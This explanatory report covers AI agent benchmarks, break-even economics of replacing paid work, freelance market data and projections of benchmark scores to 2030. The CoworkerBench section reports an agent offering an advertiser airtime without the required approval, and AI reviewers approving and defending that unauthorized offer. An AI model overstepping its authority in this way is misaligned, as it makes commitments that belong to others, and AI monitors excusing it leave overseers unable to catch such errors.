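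|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every task equally uncertain | 97% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 84.0% | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| Every task always passed or always failed | 68% | 68% | 68% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was about halfway between the extremes. It passed half the workdays every time, failed 16% every time, and gave mixed results on the remaining 34%. A firm couldn't rely on a single trial of each task to decide which ones to assign the agent, because a success would often be luck. Three successes in a row are better evidence, though the agent would presumably fail some of those workdays on a fourth attempt.

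The choice of measure matters a lot for Fable 5.2, which passed 81.0% of workdays at least once, nearly as many as GPT-6.2 Astra, but only 36.0% every time. If a buyer can look at three attempts and keep the best, the two models are almost equally useful. Choosing among attempts is realistic for a floor plan and needn't cost much, since GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost $2.28 each. But if the agent sends emails as it works, the recipients will have read the bad attempts too.

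### A workday among colleagues

CoworkerBench's tasks cover 60 occupations. In each task, the agent takes over a position in a simulated organization for a day. It starts with a job title, a folder of the material a newcomer would receive, and an inbox that may already contain requests and promises, but no brief. More work arrives by email, chat and calendar. The agent passes only if it meets every requirement for the day.

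Other AI models play the 482 coworkers, who have their own roles, goals and authority. A coworker acts only when the agent does something that affects them or when the task's script calls for it, so the agent's mistakes can have consequences without the simulation getting out of control. ORGWorld, an anonymous paper under review for a 2027 machine learning conference, also tests agents as coworkers in a simulated company, but Barres and colleagues describe its simulated coworkers as reciting prewritten lines. Scripted lines make runs easier to reproduce, while coworkers who can answer in their own words let researchers see what happens after an agent makes a promise that no scriptwriter expected.

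In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show in which an advertiser has bought time. The agent has to update the schedule, inform several departments and deal with the advertiser. It could have learned from the contract in its files that the sales manager must agree in writing before anyone offers the advertiser a replacement slot. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything correctly on one of its three attempts. On the other two, it rebuilt the schedule and told everyone who needed to know, but offered the advertiser a slot without approval. On one of those attempts, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

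A GDPval grader would have little to criticize here, because the schedule and the emails were fine as deliverables. The agent erred by making an offer that somebody else had the right to make. This was typical of the failures. On average, agents met 92.8% of the requirements they could satisfy alone with the material they had, but only 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship to other people. They did worst on discretion and fairness, at 61.3%. Their most common failure there was refusing to share a secret so carefully that the refusal itself revealed it.

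When models reasoned more, at a higher effort setting, they failed to do something they should have 30% less often, but did something they shouldn't have only 10% less often. General ability was only weakly related to discretion. Across 15 models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had a correlation of 0.30 with keeping confidences, compared with 0.87 with performance on the other requirements. The 0.30 figure is based on just 36 requirements, the ones on which human reviewers and the automated grader agreed least, so it could change considerably with a larger test.

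#### How people did in the same position

The score of 50% looks less bad next to the human results, which were much lower. Professionals who worked alone met 39.6% of the requirements and fully passed 6.2% of their workdays. But they had to learn their way around an unfamiliar company on a clock that ran eight times faster than real time, while an agent's clock advanced by 30 seconds per step however much it read. Barres and colleagues therefore treat the human scores as a minimum. An employee who had worked at the television station for a year, for example, would surely know whose approval to get before offering airtime.

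The comparison is more useful for showing which parts of the work were hard for each group. The average agent beat the professionals, most of whom had an AI assistant, by 26 percentage points on the requirements it could satisfy alone. It led by only one point on discretion and fairness, which could easily be chance. The agents' advantage in speed and reading seems to have helped a great deal with the requirements they could satisfy alone, but hardly at all with discretion and fairness.

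The choice of tasks also affects the scores. AI agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept 100. At least one of four test models had failed each of these at least once. The researchers were looking for difficult situations in everyday work, so an agent would probably pass a higher share of ordinary days. The automated grader was slightly too lenient, which raised the scores. Human reviewers checked 150 of its verdicts and disagreed with eight, all of which it had wrongly marked as passes.

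#### AI supervisors

A firm might try to solve the reliability problem by having one AI check another's work. Barres and colleagues tested something similar by giving five models the records of 446 workdays, without the list of requirements, and asking whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five models each objected to only 22% to 38% of the days that the grader had marked as failures.

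The models reviewed the two bad days at the television station 30 times in total and approved them every time. In 19 of those reviews, they mentioned the unapproved offer and defended it. Fable 5.2, for example, wrote that the slot was the programming director's to schedule. An AI supervisor of this kind would have caught few of the mistakes, because it judged what the job allowed in the same way as the agent. The grader did much better with written requirements, but somebody has to write them, and offices rarely have a complete list of what each employee may promise to whom.

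### Responsibility that lasts longer than a day

CoworkerBench covers only one day in a small organization. Tasks in *ClawMark*, a benchmark from April 2026, span several simulated workdays. Between days, new information arrives and circumstances change independently of the agent. *ClawMark* argues that in most earlier tests, the environment changes only when the agent changes it.

The strongest model in ClawMark earned 75.8 points out of 100 with partial credit, but the highest rate of complete success was 20.0%. The gap is even wider than in Agents' Last Exam, perhaps partly because circumstances change during ClawMark's tasks. Performance fell after the first outside change, which suggests the agents had trouble revising work they had already started. Today's models would very likely score higher, given how much models have improved on other tests since April.

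Noticing what needs doing is also part of a job. An agent could do every assigned task perfectly and still fail as an employee if it never noticed that a report was due. *AutoBuddy* (2026) tests this by putting an agent in one employee's workspace, with mail, chat, calendar and files, where it has to find the tasks as well as carry them out. The test's generator builds a company with projects, transactions and employment histories, and gives each employee access only to certain documents.

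Ho's experience at Epoch suggests that the content of a job also changes as AI takes over parts of it. In his example, if Claude became better than Epoch's staff at writing podcast questions in advance, the hard part would become understanding those questions and asking good follow-ups during the recording. Predictions that a job will disappear once AI can do a fixed list of tasks will therefore tend to be too early. However, an employer may still need fewer people for the work that remains, as with the drafters.

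### Which fields a test should cover

On 1 November 2026, SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields in which it thinks the best AI models are most valuable. SemiAnalysis considers it a mistake to start with industries that make up a large share of GDP, as GDPval does, or to draw on the federal classification of occupations, as Agents' Last Exam does. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that AI's effects are already very uneven across the economy and will become more so. They point out that much work doesn't justify the price of Fable 5.2, let alone that of a more expensive successor.

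GDPx therefore leaves out government and real estate. It covers finance, law, quantitative trading, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, chip and other hardware design, AI alignment, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialized data companies to make the tasks representative of their fields.

The tasks are very hard. Claude Opus 5.5 led on the day of release with 12%. By 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%, but with so few tasks the difference between them could well be chance. Both scores would be higher without the safeguards that sometimes stop these models from working on cybersecurity, biology or alignment. Kan and colleagues think either including or excluding those three fields is defensible. For a buyer, a refusal is a failure, so the lower scores, which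 count refusals, are the relevant ones. Kan and colleagues also published a version that gives partial credit in law and finance, because models succeed so rarely under strict grading that it is hard to tell which one is better.

SemiAnalysis has a good case if the aim is to predict where the most advanced models will earn money. A chip company that could bring a design to market six months earlier might pay far more for AI than it pays its designers. But if it kept all its designers, none of that spending would be revenue from replaced labor. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about an AI company's income from a test built around the most valuable uses of AI, but very little about whose wages the AI replaces.

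Estimating replaced wages requires a wider sample, with each field weighted by its total wages. Suppose an economy has two fields. In chip design, 50,000 people earn $200,000 each, or $10 billion in total. In office administration, two million people earn $50,000 each, or $100 billion. If AI could replace 40% of the paid work in chip design and 5% in administration, that would affect $4 billion of wages in chip design and $5 billion in administration. Administration would account for more than half of the affected wages, even though AI could replace a much smaller share of its work. A test that weighted the two fields equally would give a score of 22.5%, and multiplying that by the $110 billion wage bill would give almost $25 billion instead of $9 billion.

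Existing tests are far from covering the wider economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with 923 occupations and finds that only 208 occupations have any task covered by five or more test questions. Coverage is good in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) but poor in education (9 of 62) and among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89). Mercor builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps, and 29 benchmarks are a small part of what exists, but the pattern matches the earlier finding that benchmarks focus heavily on programming.

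A broader test wouldn't need hundreds of tasks for every occupation. Nurses and teachers do much of their work in person, and a test of labor replacement could count those hours as work that software can't yet take over. If it left those hours out, its score couldn't be applied to their full salaries. The calculation should also include SemiAnalysis's point about price, because an employer has no reason to spend $20 on an AI attempt at a task that a person does for $15, however good the result.

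## What pass rate makes it worth replacing a paid worker

AI that often fails can still save a buyer money if attempts are cheap and failures are easy to recognize. Someone who needs a $200 floor plan could let an AI system try first and hire a drafter only if the result is poor. The saving depends on how often the AI succeeds and on the cost of each attempt, including the time spent checking the result.

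### The break-even pass rate

Suppose an attempt by the AI costs *c*, checking its work costs *r*, and a person charges *H* for the same job. The AI succeeds with probability *p*, and the person redoes every failure from the beginning. The buyer always pays for the attempt and the check, but pays the person only when the AI fails:

expected cost = *c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*H*

Hiring the person from the start costs *H*, so trying the AI first is cheaper if *c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*H* < *H*, which simplifies to

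*p* > (*c* + *r*) / *H*

The right-hand side is the break-even pass rate. The table shows it for the Remote Labor Index, assuming that a check costs $20. The project prices are $200, the median in the index, and $600, which is close to the mean. The costs per attempt are $2.34, the average in 2025, and $50 and $150, the budgets per project in July 2026.

| Cost of an AI attempt | Break-even on a $200 project | Break-even on a $600 project |
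|---:|---:|---:|
| $2.34 | 11% | 4% |
| $50 | 35% | 12% |
| $150 | 85% | 28% |

If the agents of July 2026 had spent their full budgets, none would have saved a buyer money, even on $600 projects. To break even on those projects, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 needed to pass 12% but passed 6.3% and 8.3%. Fable 5 needed to pass 28% and passed 15.8%. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% would be enough in every case in the table except a $150 attempt at a $200 project. On $600 projects with $150 attempts, it would save a buyer about $78 per project, or 13%.

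The mean price is the better guide for a buyer with a mix of projects, because the savings from one success on an expensive project can cover the cost of several failed attempts on cheap ones. This assumes the AI passes expensive projects as often as cheap ones, which seemed roughly true in July.

The $50 and $150 budgets are upper limits, and the Center for AI Safety's July update doesn't give the average amount spent. If Fable 5 typically used half its budget, the break-even rate for a $200 project would be 48% instead of 85%. Lower token prices would also reduce the rate. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than Fable 5.1, so work that used $150 worth of Fable 5.1's tokens would cost $120 if Fable 5.2 needed as many, and the break-even rate for a $200 project would be 70%.

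The $20 cost of checking is also a guess. It would pay for a little over an hour at $17 an hour, the rate implied by the index's median price and time. The index's evaluators needed only 11 minutes on average, but they could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version, which a real buyer doesn't have. In GDPval, reviewing the work cost about 24% as much as doing it. At that ratio, checking a $200 project would cost $48, and the break-even pass rate would rise from 35% to 49% if an attempt costs $50.

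But a careful client would check a freelancer's work too. If that check also costs *r*, the break-even rate becomes (*c* + *r*) / (*H* + *r*), which is 32% for the same project with a $20 check. The formula also ignores the delay from a failed attempt, which would matter to a client who needs the floor plan tomorrow.

### GDPval's estimates of time and money saved

Patwardhan and colleagues used the same formula to estimate what an expert could save by trying AI first on GDPval's public tasks. An expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review an AI deliverable, at a cost of $86. Dividing the review cost by the cost of doing the task gives a break-even win rate of 24%, excluding the small cost of running the model.

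The table shows how many times faster and cheaper the work becomes under three arrangements. A figure below 1 means that using the AI makes the work slower or more expensive.

| Model | Win rate | No review: speed / cost | Review, one try: speed / cost | Review, repeated tries: speed / cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× / 5,172× | 0.87× / 0.90× | 0.46× / 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× / 1,265× | 1.02× / 1.06× | 1.06× / 1.22× |
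| o3 | 35.2% | 161× / 480× | 1.08× / 1.13× | 1.28× / 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× / 474× | 1.12× / 1.18× | 1.39× / 1.63× |

If GPT-5 gets one try, its work is reviewed, and an expert redoes the failures, a task costs about $307 on average. The review costs $86, the expert's rework $220, and the AI less than a dollar. This saves $54, or 15%, compared with giving the expert the task from the start. Even if GPT-5 were free, the saving would grow by less than a dollar. At about 76 cents an attempt, GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than an expert only if the buyer skips the review and uses everything it produces, however bad.

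If each attempt has the same chance of success, retrying after a failure is worthwhile whenever the first attempt was. GPT-4o is below the break-even rate, so every further attempt adds to the loss. For the better models, the estimates for repeated tries are probably too optimistic, because an AI that has failed a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. Patwardhan and colleagues think the estimates are too pessimistic in another respect, because a professional would improve the prompt after a failure and get quicker at reviewing.

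These estimates probably understate how useful GPT-5 was, because they count a deliverable as a failure unless the grader preferred it to the expert's. Many of the losing deliverables were still good enough to use. If the buyer accepted all usable work, about 80% of GPT-5's deliverables would pass, and the average cost would fall from $307 to about $159.

The same calculation gives about $142 for GPT-5.5, using its win-or-tie rate of 84.9% and assuming an attempt costs a dollar or two. The $86 review would account for most of that. Even an AI that never failed could make the work only about four times cheaper if an expert still spent nearly two hours checking each deliverable. To save more, employers would have to make checking cheaper or trust the AI enough to check only some of its work.

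### Serious errors that the check misses

The formula so far assumes that the check catches every failure. If there is a probability *q* that a serious error gets through, and such an error costs *L* on average, the expected cost rises by *qL* and the break-even rate becomes

*p* > (*c* + *r* + *qL*) / *H*

Fable 5.2 saves a buyer $78 on average on the $600 project, but a rare unnoticed error could cancel that saving. If the project is a floor plan, for example, the client might fail to notice in one case out of 100 that a wall is in the wrong place. If the builder then has to move pipes and rebuild the wall at a cost of $7,800, the average loss is also $78. A client who had used the AI 50 times without trouble could easily believe that it was saving money.

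GDPval gives some idea of how common such errors might be. Of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost to a human's, experts rated about 3% as catastrophic, which is roughly 1.8% of all its deliverables. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, about one task in 550 would end in a catastrophic mistake. If those mistakes cost about $30,000 each on average, they would cancel out the $54 saved per task. A wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud could well cost more, while insulting a customer would usually cost much less.

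People make serious mistakes too, so a fair comparison would count only the additional risk from using AI. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how often the experts' deliverables contained catastrophic errors.

### Buyers who can predict success and buyers who can't recognize it

An agent with a low average pass rate can still save money if the buyer knows which projects it will pass. Suppose a person charges $200 per project, an AI attempt costs $70 including the check, and the agent passes 15 out of 100 projects. Hiring people for all 100 would cost $20,000. Trying the AI first on every project would cost $24,000, because the buyer would pay for 100 attempts and then hire people for the 85 failures. If the buyer knew which 15 would succeed and used the AI only on those, the total would be $18,050.

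The buyer can save money without predicting perfectly which projects the AI will pass. If the buyer picked 30 promising projects and the AI passed 12 of them, the total would be $19,700, slightly less than hiring people for everything. The pass rate on those 30 projects is 40%, above the break-even rate of 35%, even though the overall rate is only 15%.

A company that orders the same kind of work every week can learn from earlier results which projects to give to AI. Agents could already do some audio jobs in 2025, when the best overall score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%, so an audio studio could have used them profitably. A homeowner redesigning one bathroom has no earlier results to learn from.

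The average pass rate overstates how useful the AI is to a buyer who can't judge the result. Trained evaluators can tell which projects passed by comparing them with a professional's version, but a homeowner might accept GPT-5.5's attractive bathroom picture without opening the broken 3D model. Having another AI check the work may not help. A client who relied on the Center for AI Safety's automated grader would have accepted at least two of GPT-5.5's bad projects for every good one.

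Such a client could hire an architect to check the work, but this raises *r*. If the architect charges $150 to check a $200 project that the AI attempted for $50, the AI would have to succeed every time for the client to break even. Clients who don't realize they need the check might still use AI, and an AI company would earn revenue from them, at least until the builder found any errors in the file.

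### Repairing the AI's work

When the AI fails, a person can sometimes repair its work instead of starting again. Suppose an illustrator charges $200 for an illustration. The AI's attempt costs $50, checking it costs $20, and the illustrator can repair it for $100. The client then pays $170 instead of $200, so trying the AI can be worthwhile even with a pass rate of zero, although the illustrator still earns half the original fee.

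Freelance clients seem to be doing more of this. According to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, Upwork found that projects to repair or finish AI work grew 70% in a year. Demand for such repairs had reached about eight times its 2023 level in both software and design. In Huxiu's example, a children's book client generates the illustrations with AI, then hires a professional to fix details, make the style consistent and prepare the pages for printing. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) relays a similar finding from the Guardian, along with freelancers' complaints that clients offer too little for the work.

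Those complaints may reflect a disagreement about cost. The client sees pictures that look nearly finished, but the illustrator may have to redraw every page to make the characters match. If repairs cost as much as new work, the formula for redoing every failure applies.

### Small freelance contracts

If these calculations describe how buyers behave, the effects should appear early in the freelance market. A client there can replace a person by not posting the next job, whereas an employer has to dismiss someone or leave a position empty. The Remote Labor Index's projects also came mostly from freelancers on Upwork, so they resemble the work sold in that market.

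The reported declines show AI replacing cheap projects first, whereas the break-even formula, with a fixed cost per attempt, suggests it should replace expensive ones first. Huxiu says Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less. Fiverr, a competing marketplace, lost 21.9% of its active buyers in a year, but the number of clients completing projects worth more than $1,000 rose 13%.

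The likely reason is that the cost of an attempt varies. A client who wants a short translation or a poster can try a chatbot for almost nothing, and can often tell within a minute whether the poster will do. Simple jobs also have higher pass rates. This fits Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), which used Upwork's earlier data to report that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work. The $50 and $150 budgets are more relevant to difficult projects, where an agent may work for hours.

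Beginners seem to have lost the most work. Entry-level posts on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for all posts, according to figures Huxiu cites from Vollna, a company that analyzes the site's job posts. In 2025, posts fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, with drops of 32% in writing and 20% in translation.

These figures don't show how much of the decline AI caused. A fall across nearly every category could also come from a weak economy or from clients moving to other websites. The Remote Labor Index does little to explain the 2025 figures, because it leaves out most writing and its top score that year was below 4%. Clients were presumably using AI for work the index excluded as too easy, or doing without the work.

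### The OpenAI and Upwork study

OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork compares AI-related job posts with other posts from the same month and narrow category of work. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports the main figures, which cover data up to April 2026 and exclude the top 1% of posted prices. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related posts, but the midpoint of the hourly range clients offered was only 1.5% higher. In a separate sample of hourly contracts, AI-related work involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

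The small difference in hourly rates suggests that clients were buying larger projects at roughly the usual rate. An AI-related project might include a prototype, a connection to the client's existing software, and testing. The figures cover the prices clients offered and the hours they bought, so they don't show what freelancers earned in a month.

Comparing posts within the same category and month removes some misleading differences, such as the price gap between translation and programming. But clients who ask for AI may also be larger companies with bigger budgets, which would raise the figures even if AI had no effect on spending. The study presents its result as an association, not as proof that adding AI to a project raises its budget.

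Average budgets can also rise while people get less work. If a client who used to post nine $100 jobs and one $1,000 job now does the small jobs with AI, the average budget rises from $190 to $1,000, but total spending on freelancers falls from $1,900 to $1,000. The OpenAI and Upwork comparison is between different kinds of posts, so this example doesn't directly explain the 52%.

### How clients choose freelancers since ChatGPT

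*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to measuring an effect of AI. It follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. It scores each kind of work using an existing estimate of the share of tasks that a language model could help a person finish in half the time or less. Translation scored highest, while audio and music production scored close to zero.

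They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how contracts changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed kinds of work. A slowdown that affected translators and music producers equally would cancel out. Contracts fell by 7.0% in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work, and by 9.6% in the last four quarters of the study.

The method measures AI's effect correctly only if both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. If companies had cut their translation budgets after 2022 for another reason, the estimate would wrongly include those cuts in AI's effect. The study also leaves out freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026. Those who lost the most work were probably more likely to leave, so the true decline may be larger.

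Earlier research on job posts found a bigger effect. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, in which posts for easily automated work fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Both figures could be right, because those researchers counted job posts, while Siddiq and Zhang counted contracts among freelancers who were active in 2022 and still had profiles in 2026.

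Siddiq and Zhang also examined how clients choose between freelancers. For each quarter, they built a statistical model that predicts a freelancer's number of contracts from the posted hourly rate and from information about skill, such as education, work history and client ratings. They measured how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions. In the most exposed work, the skill information contributed 7.8% less and price contributed 1.1% more.

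The 7.8% figure partly reflects the fall in demand, because the contributions have to add up to predicted demand. That fall explains the increase for price less easily. Price had already begun to shift slightly before ChatGPT, but only about a seventh as much as it did afterwards. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and the advantage of a strong profile shrank. Siddiq and Zhang think clients may expect AI to make freelancers' work more alike, and so see less reason to pay for experience.

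More competition among freelancers may be another reason. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled American knowledge workers and found that the share who freelance had risen from 28% to 38% in a year. The newcomers could reduce the number of contracts per person and the prices clients pay, particularly if they chose the kinds of work in which AI helps most.

Replacing freelancers is less attractive when they charge less, because *H* falls and the break-even pass rate rises. Huxiu describes a marketing consultant, Marcus Grimm, who used AI to cut his time per client from ten hours a week to five, while charging some new clients 20% more per hour. A client paying the higher rate would still pay 40% less per week than before. If the price of a $200 project also fell by 40%, to $120, the break-even rate for a $50 attempt and a $20 check would rise from 35% to 58%. AI agents therefore have to compete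 with people who use AI themselves, and in Grimm's case the AI company earns money from a tool he uses rather than from replacing him.

None of this research shows what clients did when they stopped hiring. They may have used AI for the same work, hired someone elsewhere or cancelled the project. Only the switch to AI could produce revenue from replaced labor, and it would produce little if the client used a free chatbot or a subscription they already had.

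### The wage-loss dashboard

The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) describes a dashboard that estimates the wage loss from AI per person in each US state. The estimate combines the number of job cuts that companies attribute to AI with the average salaries of the workers affected. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, counted more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of 2026.

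If each of those people had earned $90,000, the Center for AI Safety's example of a software engineer's salary, the cuts would remove $9 billion in annual pay. But the workers would lose that much in a year only if none of them found other work during that time. If they all found equally well-paid jobs after three months, they would lose $2.25 billion. The dashboard leaves out re-employment, jobs that AI creates and productivity gains, so it is closer to an estimate of the salaries attached to the eliminated jobs than of the income people lose.

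The count of job cuts could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, since that can sound better to investors than falling sales. Another may replace departing staff with AI without announcing any layoffs. Freelancers who get fewer commissions don't appear in the count either.

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard shows the job cuts alongside the Remote Labor Index's rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. Both are signs that AI is becoming more important for employment, but the dashboard doesn't test whether the rise led to the cuts. The index consists largely of design and media projects, and most of the people who lost their jobs may have done other kinds of work. Better evidence would come from comparing layoffs in occupations where AI's pass rate rose sharply with layoffs in similar occupations where it didn't.

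Surveys of workers can capture some of what the dashboard omits. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) puts the share of workers who lost jobs to AI at about 3%, based on a poll of 1,250 employed American adults. Another 6% said they had moved into roles created by AI between 2023 and 2026, and 9% reported promotions linked to it. These answers depend on people knowing why they lost or gained a job. The poll also included only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost one to AI and was still looking for another.

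## How far present scores can be projected to 2030

The best Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5% in late October 2025 to 41.3% on 9 November 2026. If it keeps rising at close to this pace, AI will complete nearly all the index's projects well before 2030. Whether AI could then do most remote work depends on much more than this trend.

### Why the doubling has to stop

A rise from 6 projects to 99 in about 375 days is slightly more than four doublings, or one every three months. The next doubling would bring the score to about 83% in February 2027, and at the same rate it would pass 100%, which is impossible, by early March. For this reason, Hinchcliffe warns against assuming that the three-month doubling will continue to 2030.

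Doubling is also a poor way to describe progress at high scores. An agent that improves from 90% to 95% completes only slightly more projects, but it fails half as many. A better measure would account for both successes and failures.

### The same pace in log-odds

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. They can grow without limit as the score approaches 100%. In October 2025 the best agent had 6 successes and 234 failures, for odds of 0.026. Fable 5.2 had 99 successes and 141 failures, for odds of 0.70. The odds grew 27-fold in 375 days, doubling about every 79 days.

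A score of 90% means 216 successes and 24 failures, or odds of 9 to 1. That is about 13 times the present odds, or 3.7 more doublings. At the same pace, those doublings would take 290 days, and the top score would reach 90% in late August 2027.

Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds. For a score *p*, written as a fraction,

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Odds that double at regular intervals form a straight line on this scale. The best score has risen from −3.66 to −0.35, and a score of 90% would be 2.20. Plotted as percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that rises fastest around 50% and slowly near 0% and 100%.

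The table shows when the top score would reach various levels if progress continued at the same pace or slowed. The dates are calculated from the published scores and are not a forecast by the index's developers.

| Top score | Same pace | Half the pace | A quarter of the pace |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 50% | December 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| 80% | May 2027 | December 2027 | January 2029 |
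| 90% | August 2027 | June 2028 | January 2030 |
| 95% | November 2027 | November 2028 | December 2030 |

Even at a quarter of the recent pace, the score would reach 90% around the start of 2030. The month is much less certain, because a single model can shift it by several months. Without Fable 5.2, the best score in November would have been 21.3%, and the same calculation would give May 2028 instead of August 2027.

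The method's record so far is mixed. In February 2026, when the top score was about 4%, it would have predicted roughly 12% for November, less than a third of the actual figure. In July it would have predicted about 35%, close to the actual figure. Both predictions were too low, but the next one could still be too high.

Progress could also slow if developers can't keep expanding computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, examines these inputs and then considers what AI might be able to do in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. These fields are far from the animation and architecture in the Remote Labor Index.

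### GDPval's early straight line

GDPval scores at first rose in a roughly straight line. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons and GPT-5, released about 15 months later, won 39.0%, a gain of 1.8 percentage points a month. The scores for o3 and o4-mini, released between those two models, fall on either side of the line.

Anyone who extended that line in August 2025 would have expected a score of 85% in the autumn of 2027. GPT-5.5 reached it in April 2026, about a year and a half early. A log-odds projection would have given about 60% for that month, which is only a little better. Both methods projected too low because progress on GDPval had sped up.

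The two tests show similar growth when scores are converted to odds. GDPval's odds doubled about every 2.7 months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, compared with 2.6 months for the Remote Labor Index. The match may be a coincidence, and GDPval's doubling time would be slightly longer if the GPT-5 score included ties, as the GPT-5.5 score does. Still, the same growth in odds can look explosive on a test where scores start near zero and steady on one where they start near the middle.

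### From a solved test to automated remote work

It is tempting to conclude that, because AI will solve the Remote Labor Index well before 2030, remote work will be automatable by then. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The best score will pass 90% well before 2030.
2. An AI system with that score could complete about 90% of similar projects for real clients.
3. The index's projects are representative of remote work.
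4. So AI will be able to do most remote work by 2030.

#### Better setups as well as better models

The projection combines scores from different test setups, which improved along with the models. Some of these improvements are hard to repeat. For example, the budget limit rose as much as fivefold, from $30 to $150 per project, and another fivefold increase would bring it to $750, more than the average project's price. If the new setup explains much of the rise in scores, progress should slow down.

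The setup probably explains only a small part of the trend. Even if it produced the whole gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, removing that gain only moves the 90% date from August to November 2027. Setups will probably keep improving too. The Center for AI Safety now runs each model in the strongest scaffold the industry offers for it, to stay close to how people use these models for real work, so a buyer could benefit from many of the same improvements.

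#### Projects that may stay out of reach

The log-odds projection assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every project. If 30% of projects were permanently out of reach, scores would level off at 70%, and an S-shaped curve with that limit can pass through the same scores for October 2025 and November 2026. For July 2026, the curve with the limit gives 20% and the curve without it gives 18%. The actual score was 15.8%, which is little help in choosing between them. The difference is larger by the beginning of May 2027, when the curve with the limit gives 62% and the curve without it gives 76%.

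A few missing skills would keep the score below 90%. Music composition makes up about 6% of the projects, so an AI that failed at music and at one other field of the same size could score 88% at most. The grading may also limit the score. Nobody has measured how often a second professional's work would pass when compared with the original professional's. If that rate were 80%, an AI could be as good as people and still never reach 90%.

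Scores on OSWorld, a test of how well AI operates ordinary computer programs, give some reason to doubt that AI progress will stall. According to Import AI, the best scores rose from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% in June 2026. Remote Labor Index scores have risen faster in log-odds, but even at OSWorld's pace they would reach 90% in January 2028.

In the later OSWorld 2.0, the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original test, and the best agent completed only 20.6% of the tasks. AI had learned to do most of the short tasks in the original test but was still unreliable at the longer ones that people do at work, so a high score on the original did not mean that AI could automate that work.

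#### Training for the test

Developers can't train on the private projects, but they could train on similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues paid an average of $41 for a finished project. At that price, 10,000 projects would cost about $410,000, which is very little for a leading AI company. The score might then rise faster than AI's ability to do other kinds of work. Hong and colleagues compare this kind of training to preparing a high school student specifically for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

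However, an AI trained on thousands of real commissions will probably get better at doing them. If a developer can automate floor plans by buying enough of them to train on, the client still saves money. Training for the test is a problem mainly when people use the score to predict success at work that has no such examples.

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) suggests identifying that work either by extrapolating from past progress or by asking what makes a task hard for AI. This includes how much training data is available and how hard it is to get feedback on whether an attempt succeeded. By the second method, freelance design is fairly easy to train for, because finished examples are plentiful and an evaluator can judge one in minutes. Keeping a client satisfied for three years is much harder to train for, since each example takes three years to produce.

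#### Clients and long responsibility

Applying the Remote Labor Index score to whole jobs is risky because the index leaves out client contact and work whose results take a long time to appear. Suppose a freelance designer spends 25 hours a week making files and 15 hours finding clients, agreeing on briefs and discussing changes. An AI that did 90% of the file-making would take over 22.5 of those 40 hours, or 56%.

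The designer could still lose their job. The same clients would take only 17.5 hours of work per week, so one designer could serve more than twice as many. If demand didn't grow, more than half of the designers would have no work, even though AI never spoke to a client. Cheaper design might increase demand, but demand would have to more than double for every designer to stay fully employed.

AI is also getting better at working with people, so it may become able to do the excluded work before 2030. There is much less evidence for this, though, because tests such as CoworkerBench are too new to have a long enough record of scores to project.

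The weakest part of the argument is therefore the claim that the Remote Labor Index represents remote work. The claim that AI's score on it will pass 90% before 2030 is fairly strong, and by 2030 AI will probably be able to complete most digital projects that come with a clear brief. But neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index is good evidence that AI will be able to take over most remote jobs.

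### Forecasts with names and dates

Public forecasts of the two scores themselves are hard to find. Most forecasters predict something broader, which makes their predictions harder to check.

Anson Ho's forecast is an exception because it concerns a particular job, Ho's own at Epoch. After AI failed all the tasks in the February trial, Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade, according to Hong and colleagues. It is unclear from their summary whether the forecast requires AI to succeed at every task or only at some. The forecast isn't due for several years, and the models that Hong tested in November still fell short of Epoch's standard.

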